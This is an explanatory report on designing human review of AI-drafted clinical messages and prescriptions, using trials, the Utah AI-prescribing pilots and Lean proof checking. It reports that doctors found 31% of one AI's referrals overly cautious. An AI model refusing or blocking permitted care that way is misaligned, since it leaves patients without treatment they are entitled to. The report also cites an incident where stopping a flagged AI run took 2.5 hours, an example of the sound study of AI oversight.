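To find L, the time one adequate review takes, a hospital could give four doctors the same 50 drafts, some with known errors, and let them work without hurrying. If they catch enough of the errors, their average time per draft is a reasonable first estimate. The average is more useful than the median because it accounts for the extra time slow drafts take. If nine drafts take two minutes each and one takes 12, the median of two minutes would suggest 20 minutes for all ten, but they take 30. At about three minutes a draft, the exercise would take ten hours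 of doctors' time. The hospital should repeat it when the tool changes substantially.

The hospital can then set a workload cap, preferably measured in minutes rather than drafts. Naito proposes estimating the work in each submission from features that software can count, such as the number of claims and pages in a patent application. For a test result, it might count the abnormal values and the medicines the patient takes. Laboratories weight different kinds of Pap slide review in much the same way. They have long used workload caps, but caps remain untried for AI approvals.

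The schedule should also include breaks. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, quotes an EU rule that people who screen cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch and must then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The same pattern would take up to a third of a doctor's reviewing time, but the doctor could see patients or return calls during the breaks.

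### Sort cases by harm and uncertainty

Giving every draft the same review time wastes some of it if errors in some drafts are far more dangerous than in others. The best evidence for sorting by risk comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

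*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds, after screening has missed them. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, but it makes an increase of more than 20% unlikely. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) with no more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

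The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so sorting alone may not explain the results. A radiologist still read every mammogram in the lowest tier. MASAI supports giving extra attention to the riskiest cases, but it isn't evidence that a doctor can safely skim the rest.

MASAI sorted cases by the risk of cancer. Hospitals may also want to sort by how likely the AI is to be wrong. *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) reports that eight pharmacists who helped design a pill-checking tool wanted to step in depending on both the risk of the drug and the AI's confidence. They also wanted an "unsure" option besides accept and reject.

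Sorting by uncertainty can fail because it usually relies on the AI's own estimate, and an AI can be confidently wrong. The draft that called a dangerously high potassium level "stable" might have gone to the lowest tier. Two tools with similar accuracy can also differ in how much review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. For a daily queue of 400 drafts at three minutes each, that difference would be almost two hours of work.

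Even a nearly perfect estimate of uncertainty can mislead the reviewer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians treated hypothetical patients who had severe trouble breathing. An AI estimated how likely each of three causes was. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced all the wrong estimates and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you". They could do this because they already knew the correct diagnoses, which no hospital would.

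| For diagnoses the AI got wrong | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Wrong estimate hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the AI's incorrect estimates prevented overtreatment but not undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an estimate for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. An "uncertain" tier could therefore leave patients worse off than no AI, so a hospital should test how its own doctors respond to the label.

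A hospital can rely less on the AI's confidence by sorting drafts according to facts in the chart. A rule could put every potassium level above a set limit in the top tier, whatever the draft says about it. Such rules can't catch an invented symptom in a visit note, so reviewers also need to examine some unflagged drafts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged a smaller share of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining this with ordinary review of other cases.

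### Decide what the reviewer sees first

For the most dangerous drafts, the screen could show the lab results and medication list before the AI's message. The doctor would record whether the patient needs urgent action, routine follow-up or nothing, and only then open the draft. In the potassium case, the doctor would have seen the dangerous result before the reassuring sentence. This might take an extra minute, which is a good reason to limit it to the top tier.

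Trials of when to show reviewers the AI's advice have had conflicting results, and reviewers who decide first can still abandon a right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment before they saw an AI's advice. The rate of automation bias was still 7%, meaning that they abandoned a correct assessment because of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to worsen the effect on performance.

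Links from each claim to its source, which NYU Langone already uses, should save the reviewer time. The form can also ask for specific evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI that wrote code. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because their generic checks couldn't expose them. "Is this draft accurate?" invites the same sort of check, so the form could instead ask "What was the potassium level?" The doctor would have to look that up, and typing the answer takes a few seconds. The idea of asking for specific evidence is an inference from the coding experiment, which didn't test it.

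### Plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the US Transportation Security Administration tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds, and US clinical laboratories must process test samples whose results the staff don't know. A hospital could test doctors in a similar way by copying a mistake its AI once made into a realistic draft message and putting it in the queue. If the doctor approved it, the software would block the message and tell the doctor about the error. Doctors should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. The errors should include omissions.

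Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors. Their detection rate is 80%, but with only 60 errors the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 68% to 88%. If the reviewers caught 42 of 60 in the next round, their rate would fall to 70%, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. It would take roughly 250 seeded errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

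The uncertainty is larger for one doctor. Someone who catches 24 of 30 also scores 80%, but the interval is about 63% to 90%. A hospital therefore shouldn't discipline a doctor over one month's result, though it could offer training to someone who scores badly for several months.

A seeded test may also overstate how well reviewers usually catch errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that people behave differently when they suspect a test. And the test covers only the kinds of error that the hospital thought to plant.

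### Recheck a random sample of approvals

A second doctor can look for the errors that nobody thought to plant. The hospital should give that doctor a random sample of approved drafts, mixed with some that the first doctor rejected, so that the second doctor doesn't know what the first decided about each one. Laboratories do a version of this when they rescreen Pap slides, and Price recommends random audits of medical AI.

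If a sample of n approvals contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 400 approvals, that is 0.75%, or up to three wrong messages a day if the hospital sends 400 a day. This assumes that the second doctor catches every error. If that doctor catches only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.1%. At three minutes each, checking 400 approvals takes 20 hours, longer than any of the other measurements.

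Time logs, by contrast, need almost no staff time. A hospital should track both how long doctors spend on each draft and how long drafts wait. When work piles up, some doctors rush and others fall behind, so shorter reviews and longer waits can both be signs of overload. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends measuring wait times to governments that want to know whether staff at AI companies can keep up with warnings about AI agents.

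### Don't judge a reviewer by the override rate

An override rate is the share of AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. If eight of 400 drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides those eight, a rate of 2%. A reviewer who approves all eight wrong drafts and overrides eight correct ones has the same rate, so a hospital that looked only at the override rate couldn't tell the two reviewers apart.

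*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual article on software security, suggests comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. According to the article, someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't reviewing. That is right over a long enough period, but 100 drafts are too few. If the error rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 drafts contain no errors. For 400 drafts, the chance is about one in 3,000, so a reviewer who overrides none of them has almost certainly missed an error.

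Agreement with a wrong AI is also poor evidence that the AI misled the reviewer. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. When the AI was wrong, their diagnosis matched its answer in 93 of 120 readings, or 77.5%. In 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a right answer to a wrong one. The cases were hard, and training or a specialist's opinion would probably help more than a warning about automation bias.

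Hospitals should also count harmful overrides. Medical Economics reports that when an AI outperforms people, their corrections can make its results worse. A second doctor can recheck a sample of overrides along with the approvals. If more overrides are wrong than right, the hospital has a reason to narrow the reviewer's role.

### Let reviewers stop the queue

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. That authority should include the right to return a single draft and to stop the whole queue. Reviewers need protection from retaliation to use it, and a version of the safe harbor that Texas gives nurses could protect doctors.

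An automatic stop would depend less on a doctor's courage. The software can roughly estimate how much review time the waiting drafts need and how much time the doctors have left. When the drafts need more time than the doctors have, it could hold the least urgent ones and notify a manager. No trial has established how well this would work. Patients whose drafts are held would wait longer for an explanation, though they would still receive their raw results.

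Staff also need to practise stopping the system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitoring system flagged an AI's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run then took 2.5 hours. A hospital that runs a drill might find that its doctors can report a faulty tool within minutes but that only the vendor can switch it off.

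Finally, the design needs a named executive who answers for the tool and the staffing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* separates three roles: an operator who approves individual actions, a supervisor who monitors the system, and an "accountable owner" who sets policy and accepts the remaining risk. It requires the owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the AI. In a hospital, the executive could sign a short document that specifies who reviews what, how long they get and what happens when the queue is full.

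The doctor would be accountable for doing the stated check, recording it honestly and reporting overload, and the executive for choosing the tool, hiring enough reviewers and acting on the test results.

This division is supported only by argument, and a hospital can't change negligence or licensing law by writing an internal policy. But the document would help a patient or a medical board see who made the decision. Writing it takes a few hours, and reading the results would take the executive perhaps an hour a month.

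### A full design for 400 drafts a day

Suppose 400 AI-drafted messages about test results arrive each day and 2%, or eight, are wrong. One doctor clears them all in 432 minutes, or about 65 seconds each. The hospital adds a second doctor, doubling the available time to 864 minutes, and sorts the drafts using rules based on each patient's chart.

The high tier contains dangerous results and every draft that advises a change of treatment. Doctors assess these patients before seeing the draft. The middle tier contains other abnormal results, and doctors read each draft against its linked sources. The low tier contains normal results that are similar to earlier ones. Doctors compare the values with the draft, and the message states that this was the only check.

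The table assumes that a doctor would miss a fifth of wrong drafts no matter how long they looked, and that each minute of review catches half of the detectable errors that remain.

| Tier | Drafts | Wrong drafts | Minutes each | Total minutes | Detection rate | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 2.0 | 5 | 200 | 77.5% | 0.45 |
| Middle | 120 | 3.6 | 3 | 360 | 70% | 1.08 |
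| Low | 240 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 120 | 23% | 1.84 |
| All | 400 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 680 | 58% | 3.37 |

On the same assumptions, the single doctor releases 4.63 errors a day, 1.16 of them in the high tier. Two doctors who spread the same 680 minutes equally across all drafts would release 3.57, with 0.89 in the high tier. So most of the overall improvement comes from the extra time. Sorting halves the errors in the high tier but raises those in the low tier from 1.07 to 1.84.

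Rechecking 20 random drafts a day takes another 60 minutes. Four seeded errors a day, two in each of the upper tiers, take 16 minutes and provide 60 results in three weeks. The total is 756 minutes, which leaves 108 for busy days, enough for 20 more high-tier drafts. The pharmacist's 40 minutes are on top of this total, and the table leaves out any errors the pharmacist catches.

On a day when one doctor is ill, the other has 432 minutes. If the hospital suspends the tests, that doctor can review all 40 high-tier drafts and 77 from the middle tier. The remaining 43 middle-tier drafts and all 240 low-tier ones, which the doctor would have approved anyway under the old arrangement, have to wait or go to a doctor from another department.

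Even the new design would let through about 110 high-tier errors in a year of 250 working days, compared with about 290 now. A hospital that found this unacceptable could switch off AI drafting for the high tier. Its doctors already spend five minutes on each of these patients, and writing a short message themselves might take little longer.

The benefit also depends on sorting the drafts correctly. If the rules sent some of the two dangerous errors a day to the low tier, doctors would miss most of the ones sent there. If about 41% went there, the hospital would release as many dangerous errors as it would by giving every draft equal time. The random rechecks would be slow to reveal this, because about 12 of the 20 drafts rechecked each day come from the low tier, and those 12 would turn up one dangerous error roughly every six weeks. The hospital should therefore recheck far more low-tier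 drafts in the first few months, before it trusts the rules.

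## When can other safeguards replace approval of each case?

In the design for 400 drafts a day, doctors spend two hours on the 240 low-tier messages and catch about 23% of the wrong ones. If software that compared each draft with the lab report caught at least as many, the hospital could drop the doctors' approval step for these messages without making patients less safe. Dropping it would also be more honest, because the messages would then carry California's disclaimer for AI-written messages that no licensed provider has reviewed.

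Approval of each case is easiest to remove when four conditions hold: someone can measure whether the outputs were right, the task is narrow enough to test thoroughly, people can find and reverse mistakes before they do serious harm, and an organisation accepts liability, so that an injured patient still has someone to claim from. A comment on a normal cholesterol value could meet all four if the hospital accepted liability. Advice to start a blood thinner fails the third because the drug can cause a brain haemorrhage, which nobody can undo.

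### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A 2024 state law lets officials suspend some rules for companies that try out AI under supervision, and in January 2026 the state announced an agreement of this kind with Doctronic, a telehealth start-up. A patient proves their identity, photographs an old prescription label and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The software checks a national prescription database, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. The software may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

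The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists about 190 drugs for the pilot. They include vitamin D, antidepressants, birth control, two blood thinners and spironolactone, the drug in the high-potassium case. The AI must ask whether patients have had the blood tests their medicines call for, but the agreement doesn't require it to see the results. The AI decides only whether to renew a prescription or refer the patient, but that decision has to account for a wide range of dangers.

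In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describe the terms of one with Nolla Health, which lets an app write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels from photographs of the patient's face. At both companies, a doctor checks everything at first, and the company earns more freedom in stages.

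| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, renewals only | Eight acne treatments, first-time and renewal |
| Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Final stage | 5–10% reviewed monthly | At least 10% reviewed monthly |
| Pass mark for moving on | None in the agreement | 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed case that required a doctor |

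Reviewing prescriptions after the fact works better for acne cream than for blood thinners. If a doctor finds a bad acne cream prescription a week later, the patient has probably had a week of dry skin, but a patient who should have stopped taking a blood thinner may already have bled.

Doctronic's AI was slow to reach the stage where it could act alone. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve each renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement lasted 12 months and could be extended once, by up to a year.

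Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewing 72% of requested prescriptions and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disagreements and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one of the two doctors supported 97% of the renewals. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

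The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Under a 95% pass mark like Nolla's, 91% would fail and 97% would pass, so how a state counts agreement could decide whether an AI starts to act alone. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered, which would make it hard to notice a question it had failed to ask.

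Agreement with doctors also doesn't show that patients do well. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later stages. An outside security test had found weaknesses that someone might exploit. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

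On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for an immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who skip that assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Officials refused the next day. Their main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. The purpose of the pilot is for Doctronic to reach a final stage where officials can no longer use that defence, because doctors will not review every renewal.

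Relations between the office and the board have since improved, and the two have set up a joint working group. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the board, lists changes including the removal of one drug and a rewrite of Doctronic's terms to clarify liability. HealthDay reports that two drugs were removed. Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

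Federal law is a separate problem because a state can't waive it. For now, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Who answers for an AI's prescription

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But the agreement does not require insurance. It does preserve patients' right to sue the company and require the company to protect the state agencies from claims.

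It is uncertain whether a patient would win. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor normally has, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. She has also criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

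The pilots still use an individual clinician's name. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state won't discipline a "named prescriber" who relies on the AI, as long as the doctor is only named on the renewal and doesn't deal with the patient directly. This protects the doctor's licence, but it doesn't stop a patient from suing them. Nolla's AI-written prescriptions will carry a clinician's name too. Using a clinician's name keeps the most misleading feature of rubber-stamping, because it suggests that somebody made a decision. Pharmacists can at least see that an AI produced the prescription, but the record would be clearer if it named the company as the responsible party.

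### Autonomous eye screening

Screening for diabetic eye disease comes closer to meeting all four conditions. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software advises either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

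The maker tested the device against an independent standard instead of asking whether doctors agreed with it. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) compared the device's results for 819 patients at ten clinics with a specialist reading centre's grading of more detailed images. The device detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

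The device therefore misses about one affected patient in eight, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should be back in a year. If the misses were independent, only about 1.6% of affected patients would be missed twice. The true figure is probably higher, because whatever hid the disease in the first photograph may hide it in the second.

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the device's performance and carries malpractice insurance for it. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should do this, because they are best placed to manage the risk. The clinic remains responsible for tasks such as taking proper photographs and acting on a referral. This division puts the cost of a misdiagnosis on the company that can improve the algorithm, and gives it a reason not to sell the device for groups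 of patients on whom it hasn't been tested.

How clinics get paid could undermine some of this caution. In July 2026 Medicare proposed a separate payment category for software-based services, including AI that reads retinal images. Holland & Knight points out that each extra use of autonomous AI costs little, so a per-use fee could encourage more screening than patients need.

### Licensing AI systems as clinicians

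Regulators can approve an eye-screening tool as a single device because it does one job. A language model can do hundreds, and its developer may change it every few months. In a 2025 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues therefore propose licensing AI much as states license clinicians. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises the paper.

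An AI system would first have to pass tests of specific skills, like a doctor's board examinations. It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, as a resident does. A licence would define its scope of practice, meaning which tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could grant narrower privileges within that scope and revoke them if local results fell short. For example, a system licensed to renew blood pressure drugs nationally might lose that privilege at a hospital where it kept missing kidney disease.

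The system would retake updated tests every year. A new federal board could put it on probation, demand a fix or suspend its licence, and a public database would list disciplined systems. The FDA would still assess products before sale, and state medical boards would still handle discipline.

Regular retesting would address a weakness of the Utah pilot. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found some of its referrals too cautious. The 91% agreement rate is for the cautious version, so a less cautious one would need its own test. The new drugs the company hopes to add would also need testing.

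Bressman thinks Utah has gone beyond an ordinary product trial and in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license medical AI formally, and Utah's officials are considering four long-term models, including a version of physician licensure.

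The proposal's liability rules help least with the riskiest tasks. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy, for instance on lower-risk tasks, while the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk ones. That makes sense if the clinician can check the output, but the endocrinologist who can't tell why a tool marked a nodule as suspicious would be no better off than today.

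### When a machine can check the work

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check an output more reliably than any reviewer. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts produced by an AI model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from basic axioms or from something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any human could read. The organisation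 that develops Lean ran the code through the kernel and confirmed the proof the next day. Programmers have written several separate versions of the kernel, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in Lean, but a human reviewer still has to check that this statement matches the result claimed in the title. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, a mismatch produces no error message, because the code still proves a true theorem about something else. For example, when Lean treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, 3 minus 5 equals 0, so a statement about differences could mean something its author never intended. The reviewer must also check the definitions the statement uses and make sure that the code contains no placeholder where a step is missing.

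When Lean checks a proof, the review time, L, falls from perhaps months to however long it takes to understand the statement being proved. A reviewer can also honestly sign off on a proof that nobody has read, by stating that they checked what it claims and that Lean checked that the claim follows.

The same approach works outside mathematics if someone can write down exactly what counts as correct. Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers use it on chip designs and that French researchers used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. An insurer could in principle prove that its software applies its coverage rules as written. A hospital could use simpler automatic checks to confirm that a dose is below the maximum or that a number in a draft matches the patient's chart.

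Few clinical judgements can be checked this way, because nobody can fully define a correct answer. Suppose a patient asks to renew a drug and mentions a headache or a rash. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a clinician has to judge whether the medicine caused the symptom. The correct answer may depend on how the rash looks, what else the patient takes and how much they would mind changing drugs.

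A proof also shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and in medicine the error is often in the premises. If the patient forgets to mention a second medicine, a system that reasons flawlessly can still recommend a dangerous renewal. The outcome may not show whether the decision was right either, since some patients recover after a bad decision and others get worse after a good one.

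### Objections to removing the approval

Many patients want a person who answers to them. In Pew's survey, far more US adults accepted AI explaining lab results with a final human review than without one, so a hospital that drops the review goes against that preference. But people who ask for a final review presumably want someone to read the message, and a doctor who approves 400 drafts a day can't read each one. If patients know that nobody checked a message, they can ask for a doctor, as Utah's patients may do at any point in a renewal.

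The alternative to AI may also be no doctor at all. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) argues that because of such problems, the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis instead of outright dismissal. These problems justify offering patients the choice to use the AI, but they don't show that it is safe.

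Rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose an AI causes one serious injury in every 5,000 renewals. If each of the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages renewed one prescription, there would be a 78% chance of no injuries. At 10,000 renewals a month, the AI would injure two patients a month. A 5% sample would include one of them about every ten months, and the reviewer might still not recognise the mistake.

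Doctors who approve renewals one by one would miss some of these errors too, but each approval gives them a chance to stop an error before it reaches the patient. The best substitute is to track what happens to every patient instead of rereading a sample of decisions. Doctronic must report harm it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company. Matching all renewals to hospital records would find far more of these cases. Detecting a small increase in bleeding would still require many patients, because some people on blood thinners bleed even when the prescription is right.

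A company may also have less to fear than a doctor. A doctor who loses a licence loses a career, whereas Utah's main sanction against Doctronic is to end the agreement, after which the founders could run another business. A start-up with no money left can't compensate anybody. But a company can correct a fault for all its patients at once, which no individual signer can do, and a large claim gives it a reason to look for the fault. That reason is strongest if the company can't escape the claim. Utah could make these agreements conditional on insurance that continues to pay claims after the company has closed.
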